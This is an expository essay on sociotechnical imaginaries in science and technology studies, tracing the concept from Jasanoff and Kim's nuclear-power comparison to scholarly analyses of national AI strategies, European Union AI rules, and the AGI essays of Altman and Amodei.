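# Sociotechnical Imaginaries and AI: How Scholars of Science and Technology Study Visions of the Future

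## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a vision, shared by many people and supported by institutions, of a good society attainable through science and technology. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Sang-Hyun Kim, later of Hanyang University in South Korea, introduced the term in 2009. They work in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. The noun "imaginary" comes from older social theory. Benedict Anderson had explained nations as communities that people imagine together, and the philosopher Charles Taylor wrote of "social imaginaries", the common sense and unspoken assumptions of a society in a given period. Jasanoff thought that theorists in this tradition paid too little attention to science, technology and infrastructure. STS lacked a detailed account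 of political power.

Scholars have since applied the concept to government AI strategies and to the companies that build AI systems, and some conclude that a particular vision of AI lacks democratic legitimacy. How well such a conclusion holds depends largely on what a researcher must show before calling something an imaginary.

### Nuclear power in two countries

The original worked example is Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. It is part of a larger project that also covers Germany, according to the *NSF Summary and Proposal* from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society.

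The United States and South Korea both linked nuclear power with nationhood, but in very different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, and its central idea was "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which treated nuclear power as part of building up the nation. Jasanoff and Kim trace this idea through presidential speeches of the 1950s and 1960s and into the 1972 constitution, where a new article called for encouraging science and technology for the sake of the national economy. The contrast also appears in liability law. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for a nuclear accident at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. It later raised the cap to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of $10 billion.

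The two countries then faced some of the same shocks, including the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the spread of the anti-nuclear movement, but responded very differently. Jasanoff and Kim attribute the difference to the two imaginaries. That is plausible, but the countries also differed in wealth and political system, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a shared vision. The *Methodological Pointers* from Jasanoff's program at Harvard acknowledge that interpretive comparison does not necessarily aim at causal claims that hold across cases. The comparison is more useful for revealing each country's assumptions, since an American reader may not notice that "containment" is a choice until they see the Korean alternative.

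### From nations to other groups

In 2009 Jasanoff and Kim defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show up in the design and fulfillment of "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". The nation is part of the definition, so a company could not have an imaginary in this sense.

In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Shared understandings of social life and social order animate these visions, and people consider that order "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". Under this definition, corporations, social movements and professional societies can have imaginaries, as nations can. One chapter covers the agricultural company Syngenta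 and its part in Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop. Most of the other chapters still focus on nations, as Matthew Paskins observed in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science.

The difference in wording matters for work on AI. A study of national AI strategies, such as Bareis and Katzenbach's, fits either definition, but a study of an AI company fits only the later one. If a paper on an AI company credits the 2015 wording to the 2009 article, readers can't see that the definition had to change before it covered companies.

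### What each part of the definition asks for

To say that a vision is *collectively held*, a researcher needs evidence that people other than those who wrote it down share it. As a rough test, the Harvard program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* says that an individual's vision, however persuasive, becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Documents are the easiest evidence to get but the weakest on this point, because official texts tend to favor the imaginations of elites. A ministry's white paper, for example, is good evidence of what the ministry hopes for but weak evidence of what the country hopes for. The *Methodological Pointers* recommend adding interviews, observation, and the study of public controversies, in which less powerful people make their own ideas known.

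Even good evidence of wide support can be hard to interpret. Jasanoff and Kim mention a plan to supply South Korean reactors to North Korea, which people in the South generally welcomed, including many activists who otherwise opposed nuclear power. The activists may have shared more of the state's vision than they admitted, but people also expected the project to ease tension between the two Koreas, and that alone might explain their support.

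The condition *institutionally stabilized* is easier to document because institutions leave statutes, budgets and agencies. But a single law shows only that a government adopted an idea once. To count as stable, the idea must have lasted, ideally through a crisis or a change of government, so a strategy document published last year is not enough by itself.

A vision can also meet this condition but not the previous one. *Shaping the future*, a review of the whole literature by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025), describes a Swedish study by Christiansen and Carton of negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the vision, and it gained a place in policy, but it never resonated much in the wider society.

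*Publicly performed* means that people act the vision out where others can see it. In 1956, for example, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, gave a speech at an "Atoms for Peace" exhibition in Seoul. A chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* on Rwanda describes the opening of a telecentre, a public site for computer access, where schoolchildren sang and put on a skit about how computers would transform their lives. The evidence for this condition is a record of the event and, better, of the audience's reaction. Paskins complains that the book rarely goes that far, and that the Rwanda chapter mentions the skit without discussing what was in it.

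STS scholars call a statement about the future *performative* when it helps to bring that future about. A public performance such as a launch ceremony may have no such effect, so anyone who claims one has to trace money, rules or equipment back to the vision. Jasanoff wants imaginaries to have material effects. Bacchi (2022) points out in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections* that Jasanoff draws on research into sociotechnical systems to show that imaginaries are more than fantasies. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible*, a critical overview of the concept's use in energy research, lists how to measure such effects among the questions that the definition leaves open.

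The word *desirable* refers to the values of the people who hold the vision. Researchers need not share those values, and whether they may judge them is a separate dispute. They look for evidence of what the holders count as a good life or the public good, and for whom. A vision of a desirable future can include fear. In the American vision of containment, the technology is frightening, and the desirable future is one in which the state keeps the danger in check.

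### Co-production and the four phases

In the last part of the definition, social order is both "attainable through" and "supportive of" science, so each influences the other. This reflects co-production, Jasanoff's older thesis that knowledge and technology take shape together with social order. A nuclear program, for instance, leads to regulators and liability rules, which in turn affect which plants a country builds and what its citizens expect from the state. A study that looks only at how a vision shapes a technology therefore misses how the technology shapes society. Many combinations of technology and society are possible at any moment, but only a few come about. According to the Harvard program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, imaginaries help explain why some win support over others.

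Jasanoff's conclusion to the 2015 book describes four phases in the life of an imaginary:

- **Origin.** An individual or a small elite group forms a vision. The book's example is Cecil Rhodes, the colonial politician and mining magnate, whose personal vision for South Africa rested on mining, agriculture and buildings that kept races apart.
- **Embedding.** The vision becomes attached to tangible things, institutions and habits. Rhodes's vision grew into a collective one that supplied infrastructure for a racist state in the twentieth century.
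- **Resistance.** Other people object, protest or propose a different future. Hendriks and colleagues cite Delina's study of a pro-coal imaginary, built on secure domestic energy, that met growing opposition from people who wanted a just and democratic energy transition.
- **Extension.** The imaginary moves to a new place, and people there remake it. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff followed what looked like a single model of innovation, that of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, into three countries. In Britain it became a local project at Cambridge University, in Portugal a nationwide network for catching up, and in Singapore a way for a small city-state to join global alliances.

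The phases describe a common path, but not every vision follows it. Some meet no resistance, and many never get past the first phase. Sippel and Visser argue that scholars should also study how imaginaries end and what they leave behind, such as roads and buildings.

### Vanguard visions and expectations

Stephen Hilgartner uses the term *vanguard vision* for a future that a small group promotes but that is not yet widely shared. Even if it has rich backers and excellent publicity, such a vision becomes an imaginary in Jasanoff's scheme only when a community adopts it, which may never happen. An executive's essay about the future of AI, for example, could express either one. Scholars cannot tell which from the text alone, so they have to look at who else has taken up the idea.

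An *expectation* is narrower than an imaginary. The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology attract money, attention and support in the present. Borup and colleagues, in a standard definition from 2006, call expectations "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Meyer's study of Industry 4.0, the German push to digitize manufacturing. Industry associations told their members that the technology would optimize processes and open up new business models. These promises were expectations, and they helped companies justify particular investments. The imaginary was the broader picture of Germany's industrial future and of social progress. A factory owner could believe the promise about processes and buy the machines without caring much about that broader picture.

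The distinction affects what researchers can conclude. A rise in investment after a wave of promises is decent evidence that expectations influenced investors, but it does not show that they, let alone the public, shared a vision of the good society.

### How scholars have used the concept

The concept has spread widely. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book. They kept English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned Jasanoff or the concept by name (177), or used a related term such as "visions" or "expectations" (435). They then excluded half of these 612 articles because they mentioned imaginaries only in passing or merely summarized the idea, leaving 306 articles published from 2011 to 2021 in 150 journals.

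Energy was the most common topic, and nuclear power was the most studied energy source. Biomedicine and health formed another large group. AI was grouped with data, digitalization, social media and the internet, and much of the work in that group concerned schools and "smart cities". The review gives no separate count for AI. Its search ended almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how scholars have used the concept since AI became a mass product. Fewer than ten of the studies were historical. Most dealt with visions from the 2000s and 2010s, which is awkward because applying the concept involves judging whether a vision has lasted.

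Hendriks and colleagues mostly welcome this growth, and much of their review shows how geographers and others have improved on the original idea. But they warn that scholars can apply the concept "over and over again" with little deeper analysis, and so cut it off from the theory it came from. We can't judge from their numbers how common this is, because they began by excluding the scholars who used the concept most casually.

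### Is the concept too vague?

Some critics think the definition itself is a problem, as well as careless use of the term. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *The voyages of concepts*, argues that the definition's conditions must vary independently and by degree. A vision might be loudly performed but barely shared, or firmly built into law but hardly performed at all. Two "imaginaries" that differ this much may not be the same kind of thing. He also finds the idea of communal adoption unclear. When many people come to hold a vision by influencing one another one at a time, it is hard to say whether a community has adopted it or it has just spread. Carrigan suspects that scholars call a vision communal because it has spread, in which case the word does not explain why it spread. He adds that a company or a movement contains factions with their own visions, and that talk of a single imaginary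 tends to obscure them.

Rudek makes the related complaint that the definition, though comprehensive, does not explain why or how a particular vision comes to be collectively held, or how some imaginaries become dominant while others remain alternatives.

Jasanoff has responded to loose use of the concept, though not to these critics by name. In *Renewing the Future*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2021) agree that energy researchers have not theorized it well, and they propose returning it to the framework of co-production along three dimensions: integration, symmetry and reflexivity. Similarly, according to the Harvard program's guidance, good concepts are elastic but have boundaries, and they lose their meaning when people apply them indiscriminately.

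This is a reasonable answer to the charge of shallow use, since a researcher who takes co-production seriously will look at institutions and practices as well as slogans. It answers Carrigan's objection less well, because it doesn't specify how many people must share a vision, or how long the vision must last, before it counts as an imaginary. That gap would be tolerable if scholars reported the evidence for each condition separately. Readers could then see, for example, that a vision has a budget and a ministry behind it but no known public following.

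## Government visions in national AI strategies and European Union rules

Since 2017, many governments have published national AI strategies, which combine research funding and plans for regulation with a picture of the society that AI is supposed to help build. These strategies seem a natural place to look for sociotechnical imaginaries, because governments back the visions in them with money and authority. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and later studies regularly build on their work. Some scholars cite the article as 2022, the year it appeared in print.

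### Fourteen documents from four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach analyzed five American documents and three each from China, France and Germany. They included any document that a government in office had labeled and published as an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020, as long as it contained policy measures. They made an exception for one Biden administration document from June 2021.

The documents differ in kind. China's main text is a long development plan, while the French material includes a speech by President Emmanuel Macron, and one of the American documents is the summary of a White House summit with industry. Politicians tend to speak more grandly at a summit than officials write in a paper on technical standards, so some of the differences between countries may be due to the type of document.

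Bareis and Katzenbach used discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts frame an issue. They first read all the documents for recurring themes, then grouped these into building blocks common to all four countries and worked out how the blocks fit together into a single story. They focused on the underlying argument more than on the funding and regulation that the governments announced. Because this method produces quotations rather than counts, it is hard to tell how typical a given passage is.

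### From an unstoppable technology to a necessary leader

Governments begin by presenting AI as something that will happen to everyone, either as a break with all previous history or as the latest in a line of great transformations. The Chinese government wrote in its 2017 plan that AI would "profoundly change human society and life and change the world". At the White House summit, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, placed AI in a tradition of American triumphs that included oil and medicine. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions make it seem that technology acts by itself and people can only adapt. They draw on Leo Marx and David Nye's idea of the "technological sublime", the awe that people once felt before nature and later transferred to railways and other machines.

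Governments also cite competition to present AI as necessary as well as inevitable. The German government warned in its High-Tech Strategy that in this phase of digitalization "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense predicted that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower the country's standard of living. When security and prosperity seem to depend on AI, a government that delays adopting it appears to put the country at risk.

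In the last step, governments admit that the outcome is uncertain and offer to lead. Macron told his audience, "You can count on me," and promised to build the renaissance that Europe needs. The Chinese government called for strong leadership and for carrying out its plan "with a spirit of hammering nails". Kratsios wanted industry, universities and government to share the work.

This last step fits badly with the first, because if AI is a historical force that sweeps over society, a president can seemingly do little about it. Bareis and Katzenbach call the turn to leadership a "somewhat inconsistent departure" from the earlier determinism. They explain that the inconsistency is useful, because inevitability discourages people from asking whether to adopt AI at all, while uncertainty gives leaders a reason to step in.

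The inconsistency is milder than Bareis and Katzenbach suggest. A government can believe that AI will arrive whatever the government does, and also that it can influence who benefits. These beliefs conflict only if the government also thinks that AI's social effects are fixed, and the German government, for example, wrote of "shaping the structural changes" that digitalization brings. A claim can also be both rhetorically convenient and true. Bareis and Katzenbach considered AI "severely hyped" in 2021, but the forecast of large disruption looks more plausible since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their criticism applies more to the conclusion that every key sector must adopt AI because it will matter a great deal.

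Close reading also can't show whether the people who wrote the strategies intended any of this. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) offers a little evidence that they did. The researchers analyzed 22 European strategies, 1,068 pages in all, and found a similar pairing of hope with the fear of falling behind. One of the researchers also took part in three drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had helped write strategies. These insiders repeatedly explained that the texts frame AI as inevitable, and as guided by values, in order to legitimize later action. One insider spoke of "creating something like a political mandate for action". Three interviews are very few, and the team used them mainly as background, but they support the interpretation that Bareis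 and Katzenbach reached from texts alone.

### Four national visions

The governments tell much the same story, but the futures they describe at the end of it are different:

- **Germany.** AI will strengthen manufacturing under the label "AI made in Germany", in keeping with ethical values such as "self-determination for each and every citizen".
- **France.** AI will serve humanity, for example by detecting disease early and making city transport free of emissions. Macron cited Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control.
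- **United States.** Free markets and American ingenuity will make AI a source of national greatness. The Trump administration wanted to "empower the American worker" and remove barriers to innovation.
- **China.** AI will help the state keep order. The government wanted systems that monitor public safety, give early warning of trouble and track changes in how groups of people think and feel.

Each portrait rests on a few quotations and matches what many readers would already have guessed about the country. These portraits call for some caution, because a researcher who looks for national character in a long document will usually find it. The Chinese government also presented AI as a remedy for an aging population and environmental limits, which is fairly similar to the French list.

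Another problem with the American portrait is that four of the five documents date from Trump's first term, and Bareis and Katzenbach note that American policy on AI had changed substantially after the 2016 election. If a vision changes with the president, it belongs to an administration, and calling it the nation's requires evidence from several administrations. Their only evidence from Biden's is a document about a task force on research resources, in which they find the same nationalist tone.

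### Do strategies lock countries in?

Bareis and Katzenbach's most ambitious claim is that when a government attaches money and rules to a vision, it sets the country on a path that becomes hard to leave. They take the mechanism from the sociology of expectations. Van Lente and Rip described in 1998 how an option turns into a promise, and the promise into a requirement that engineers must work on and others must support. Borup and colleagues added in 2006 that expectations can lead to "lock-in or irreversibility". Politicians also come under pressure, because they lose face if they fail to deliver.

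Bareis and Katzenbach make a stronger claim in their abstract, where the visions "yield a performative lock-in function", than in the body of the article, where path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". The evidence supports only the weaker claim. They refer to "massive resources and investments" but report no payments or contracts, and in 2021 most of the strategies were only two to four years old. They also acknowledge that putting a vision into practice involves resistance and unforeseen obstacles. To measure lock-in, a researcher would have to find out how much a government had spent and what it would cost to change course.

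The German cabinet decided in 2020 to raise funding for its strategy from 3 billion to 5 billion euros by 2025. In March 2024 the federal government told opposition members of parliament that it had made 3.5 billion available and paid out about 1.97 billion, less than 40 percent of the announced 5 billion (Bundesregierung 2024). It had committed a further 1.04 billion. Of these figures, the committed money is the closest to lock-in, because a government can't easily take it back. The strategy had also survived a change of government, which is decent evidence of stabilization.

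France changed course more. Its national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviews the record in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The state spent about 1.3 billion euros from 2018 to 2022, mainly to strengthen research. Several other priorities, such as training and help for the industries most affected by AI, made little or no progress. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the government budgeted 1.1 billion euros, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of that by the end of June 2025. Public finances were tight, and the government also had to move money to generative AI, which it had not anticipated before ChatGPT. Macron announced a third phase in February 2025.

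Both governments have thus kept backing AI, and they face pressure to keep their promises. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister responsible for AI, the French deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the government's announcements, including a figure of 109 billion euros, with the auditors' findings. But France also cut its plans and reordered its priorities within a few years, partly in response to an American product, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in to a particular national path. Continued support for AI in general doesn't prove lock-in either, because governments may have noticed that the technology was improving.

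There is less evidence for the other two countries. Richter's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI*, describes how the US government and large technology companies came together in September 2025 to "power American AI dominance". In China, the AI company DeepSeek's advances are closely tied to a political agenda. Both examples suggest that the ambitions have lasted, but they are little help in judging how much the countries would lose by abandoning them.

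### More than one vision per country

The strategies don't show whether anyone outside government shares these visions. To find out, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025) interviewed 40 experts for *Negotiating AI(s) futures*: 18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China. Katzenbach also co-wrote the study of strategies. The team coded each interview for, among other things, who promoted a vision of AI and how desirable it was.

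They found three dominant imaginaries in each country. In Germany, public officials, industry associations and NGOs hoped to secure "digital sovereignty" through well-regulated innovation. Companies and unions put more weight on international cooperation and considered European rules too general. Academics, with some support from NGOs and industry, saw AI as a tool that must stay under human control.

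The American government and technology industry promoted a race for global dominance. The large companies also promoted AI as the key technology of the future and themselves as central to its regulation. American academics, NGOs and journalists, like many Germans, preferred to call AI a tool. In China, interviewees described AI as a trustworthy solution to problems such as crime and inequality, but they also saw their country as a "stumbling AI superpower" and complained of a technology culture focused on quick returns.

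These results complicate the idea of one vision per nation, because people disagree within countries and share some ideas across them. The AI race, for example, came up in all three countries, always with a fear of being left behind.

Official visions do have some following, however. Richter and colleagues conclude that companies in Germany and China took up imaginaries that began with their governments. Strategy documents alone could not show that others shared these visions. The Chinese case is harder to interpret because people there may be careful about what they tell foreign researchers, and Chinese journalists declined to be interviewed. But some Chinese interviewees criticized the state's top-down support for favoring large companies, so they were not just repeating official policy.

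The sample has other gaps. All ten interviewees in China came from universities or industry. Richter and colleagues list government among the sectors they covered, but their breakdown of interviewees has no government category, so the accounts of what governments want seem largely secondhand. Richter notes in the thesis that the release of ChatGPT changed how people talked about AI during the research, so some apparent disagreements may reflect the date of the interview. Interviews with 40 experts can show that rival visions exist, but not how many people hold each one.

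The number of imaginaries also depends on the definition. Richter and colleagues include visions of undesirable futures, whereas Jasanoff's 2015 definition covers only desirable ones. The complaint about quick returns mostly criticizes the present and would hardly count as an imaginary under her definition. Even without that complaint, the interviews show that the four visions Bareis and Katzenbach describe are best read as official ones that compete with others in their own countries.

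### Three European Union texts

Many of the German interviewees believed their country's future in AI depended on Europe and its rules. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) looked for the vision behind those rules. "Technosolutionism" means treating social problems as technical ones. The two researchers compared the 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the binding AI Act of 2024, and the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

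Because the European Union is not a nation, the study depends on the broader 2015 definition of an imaginary, though it credits a version of that wording to the 2009 article.

They coded each text on eight dimensions: the desired future, geopolitics, the justification for acting, the responsible actors, whether AI is a problem or a solution, the policy issues, the risks, and the function AI is meant to serve. The texts differ most clearly on four of these.

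| | Ethics guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) | Code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired future | Europe leads in advanced and ethical technology | AI is a tool that increases human well-being | Companies keep safety frameworks up to date and release models only when the risks are acceptable |
| Responsible actors | EU institutions, developers, executives, regulators, citizens and civil society | Mostly the companies and bodies that provide or use AI, plus individuals, who should become "AI literate" | The companies that sign, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
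| Problem or solution | Both | Benefits in almost every area, with some risks | A systemic risk that companies can manage through monitoring |
| Risks | Manipulation, surveillance, opacity and inequality | A scale of risk levels, with bans at the top | Systemic risks, which call for technical safeguards and cybersecurity |

The expert group warned in 2019 that no ethics code could replace "ethical reasoning itself", and wanted many kinds of people to take part. Under the code of practice, by contrast, a company earns trust largely by keeping records, such as test results and reports on each model. In Oleart and Flores Moleón's view, the EU gradually turned ethical ideas into procedures. They also find that the later texts neglect AI's environmental effects, which the expert group had considered.

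Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge that the three texts are not equivalent, but they understate how much this matters. An advisory group can write about ethical reasoning because nobody has to enforce its advice, while a code on compliance has to specify what companies should do. Much of the shift from ethics to paperwork would therefore have happened even if the EU's vision had stayed the same.

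The conventions of legal drafting can also mislead researchers. Oleart and Flores Moleón consider it significant that the AI Act does not name the big technology companies, but laws normally impose duties on categories such as "providers". They sensibly gave less weight to metaphor than to actors and justifications because the Act's language is so formal. Yet their quotations from the Act come from its recitals, the introductory passages in which lawmakers explain their aims. Recitals are useful for studying a vision, but they are a poor guide to what the law requires. For example, Oleart and Flores Moleón write that the Act does not acknowledge AI's environmental impact, but an annex requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. This duty is modest and doesn't overturn their broader point, but someone who read only the recitals would miss it.

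A finished law also doesn't show what people disagreed about beforehand, or how many of them shared the vision behind its wording. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a 2023 study by Bakiner examined 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found competing imaginaries. Respondents disagreed about the nature of AI and how far law should guide technology, and some disagreed with the lawmakers.

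It is also unclear how stable that vision is. In November 2025, less than a year and a half after the Act's adoption, the Commission proposed loosening parts of it. Oleart and Flores Moleón see the proposal as an acceleration of the existing approach, since in their view the EU had always favored innovation. A researcher who treated the passages promising protection as central to the vision would be more likely to see a retreat.

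In their title, they also claim that the EU "reproduces" a way of thinking from Silicon Valley. All three texts they coded are European, so the coding can't show where the ideas came from. They cite other research on the industry's heavy lobbying in Brussels, which makes influence plausible. To trace the ideas, they would have needed to compare the EU's texts with what the companies were writing and follow particular passages through the drafts.

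## Company visions of artificial general intelligence

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also publicly describe the society they expect those systems to create. In September 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a short essay on his personal website. In October, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, posted an essay more than ten times as long. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares the two essays and concludes that they use the same rhetorical methods to construct the same imaginary of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

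In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) predicts "massive prosperity", a personal team of AI experts for everyone and, eventually, a repaired climate and a space colony. He writes that superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and imagines the five to ten years after it arrives, when biologists might make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. He also hopes for rapid growth in poor countries and a revival of liberal democracy.

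### From states to companies

Jasanoff's 2015 definition already allows companies to have imaginaries, but Barkett thinks this needs a better justification because companies and states have different kinds of authority. A state can appeal to elections, territory and, in the end, force, while OpenAI and Anthropic have technical capacity and capital. Barkett focuses on what a vision does, regardless of where its author's authority comes from. A government's science policy and a chief executive's essay can both make one future seem natural and one institution seem its proper steward. Both rely on public performance backed by an institution, so Altman's predictions carry more weight than the same predictions would from an anonymous blogger.

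Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes an essay about the fate of civilization is helping to create a new role, the authorized steward of humanity's technological future, and then speaks in that role. Someone with a business background might see the essays as ordinary signals to investors and regulators, because talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian aims make strict regulation less likely. Barkett accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete, since it takes the companies' interests as given.

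The argument from function lets researchers apply the concept more widely, but it also requires stronger evidence. If a vision counts as an imaginary because of what it does, a researcher has to show what it did. This is hard even with government strategies, which have budgets, and Barkett has only the two essays. The essays may be what Hilgartner calls vanguard visions. Barkett also uses that term for them, and it is the safer label. Like Oleart and Flores Moleón, Barkett credits the 2015 definition to the 2009 article.

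### Four rhetorical operations

Barkett finds four operations in both essays. In *self-exemption*, a writer disclaims a prophet's authority and then uses it. Amodei begins by explaining that he has rarely written about AI's benefits because he does not want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes it when AI leaders talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Amodei's essay does contain this contrast, but Barkett misquotes part of the passage. Amodei objects to seeing technological goals in "essentially religious terms", and the phrase "quasi-religious" is not his.

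The example from Altman is much weaker. Barkett writes that both essays open by disclaiming the role of prophet, but the passage from Altman's comes well past the middle. In it, Altman says that the new age brings "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" but that its benefits make them worth facing. He admits that the technology is risky, but he doesn't disclaim the role of prophet. He comes closest when he says that the future will be "so bright that no one can do it justice" in writing, but that is hardly a modest prediction.

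*Teleological naturalization* means presenting AGI as the next stage of a history that was already heading there, when it depends on choices by companies and investors. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and then describes "the path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone decides to walk it. Altman also sums up the recent history of AI as "deep learning worked", which Barkett reads as leaving out human choice. But Altman's next line adds that "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which was a choice, although he is vague about who made it.

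Amodei argues that basic intuitions about fairness and cooperation tend to lead to democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get humanity there faster. He calls one hopeful outcome an "eternal 1991", after the period when Francis Fukuyama wrote of liberal democracy's final triumph. Barkett takes this to mean that AGI will make the triumph permanent, but Amodei considers it "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy by its nature. Barkett's reading has better support near the start of the essay, where Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", though he thinks people will have to fight for a good political outcome.

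*Qualified acknowledgment* means conceding a risk and then fitting it into an optimistic story. Altman, for example, expects significant changes in labor markets but says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

Amodei spends much longer on what could slow progress, such as missing data, laws, and the time experiments take. Barkett thinks this discussion mainly makes guesses look like calculations, and describes Amodei's estimates as ranging from a 10-fold to a 1,000-fold acceleration. But Amodei's highest figure, 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, is only 100 to 200 times the normal rate. The limits also affect his predictions. He is "very skeptical" that biologists could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. He is less confident about economic growth than about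 medicine, and calls rapid catch-up growth in sub-Saharan Africa a "dream scenario".

*Implicit indispensability* makes a company seem necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. According to Barkett, one way to do this is to use a "we" that can refer to humanity or to the company. Altman never names OpenAI, but he writes that "we need to drive down the cost of compute" so that AI reaches as many people as possible, and OpenAI itself needs cheap computing power.

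This operation is harder to find in Amodei's essay. Barkett says that neither writer mentions the commercial dynamics of AGI, but Amodei writes that "powerful market forces" drive AI development. Amodei also says it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance expression for promoting your own investments. He names Anthropic three times, not two as Barkett counts. That is still rare, and Barkett treats the company's near-absence as a sign of its importance, but a reader could just as easily have interpreted frequent mentions the same way.

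### Does the companies' position explain the likeness?

Barkett attributes the shared pattern to the two companies' position. Both are developing a technology with enormous stakes, under little regulation, while the public questions their motives. Barkett thinks their leaders are therefore compelled to tell a story that makes their authority seem natural. Otherwise, the companies would have had good reason to sound different, since they are competitors with different cultures and attitudes to risk.

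Two texts are not enough to establish this. Amodei published a few weeks after Altman and could have read his essay. He had also worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so they had absorbed many of the same ideas. Or both men may have believed what they wrote, which is plausible given how fast AI has advanced since.

Barkett concedes that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain part of the similarity between the essays. Agreement can even be good strategy in a young industry, because every company gains when investors and officials take the field seriously. But Barkett argues that imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the essays share an underlying structure despite large differences in style. I don't think this argument does much to rule out sincere belief as an explanation. People who expect a technology to be powerful, beneficial and somewhat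 dangerous will tend to write essays with roughly this structure, whatever their job.

The pattern extends beyond companies. Governments also present AI as inevitable, and Barkett cites historians who found a similar rhetoric of transcendence around earlier digital technologies. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from the genre.

A contrasting case would help, such as a company in the same position whose leader writes differently. Barkett answers that no other company combines a strong emphasis on safety, a policy focus, technical leadership and claims about the fate of civilization. Barkett considers this informative because it narrows the claim, but it leaves almost no cases on which to test the claim. One of the four conditions also overlaps with what Barkett wants to explain, since companies that make claims about civilization can be expected to publish essays containing them.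 Barkett suggests that researchers look next at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

It is also unclear what kind of hedging would count against the reading. Barkett sensibly proposes that an acknowledgment is genuine if it narrows the later claims, introduces real alternatives or persists through the rest of the essay. But Barkett applies this test by asserting that Amodei's essay is no narrower than it would have been without its cautious preface, which nobody can check. Amodei's doubts about democracy look genuine by this test, since he later repeats that victory is not assured.

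Amodei has since written a follow-up. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes it as an essay about AI's dangers and the need to minimize them. If that essay also counts as qualified acknowledgment, the category probably covers almost anything an AI executive could write. Researchers could make the test fairer by setting their coding rules first, then applying them to later essays and to writers who do not run AI companies.

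### OpenAI in 44 texts

Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, studied a single company through more varied material. Their 44 texts include OpenAI's blog posts, congressional testimony, lobbying, patents, lawsuits and leaked emails, as well as podcasts and magazine journalism. They conclude that OpenAI's leaders want the company to be AGI's "creator and gatekeeper". They identify four themes:

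- a new Cold War between China and Western democracies
- Silicon Valley ideals of freedom and openness, set against the threat of superintelligence
- the company's vision of itself as neutral infrastructure for a free market, despite its origins as a non-profit
- the promise that AI will solve global problems

Nieborg and colleagues explain particularly well how the idea of inevitability supports OpenAI's other arguments. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. If nobody can stop it, the remaining question is who should build it. In 2025 the company warned that an estimated $175 billion in investment funds would go to projects backed by China if the United States did not attract the money. OpenAI has also regularly asked governments to regulate AI, which Nieborg and colleagues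 interpret as an attempt to set the rules in its own favor.

The warning about investment is relevant to Barkett's argument because OpenAI wrote openly about money and competition in that document. Altman may therefore have left business out of his essay more because personal essays conventionally omit it than because of the company's position.

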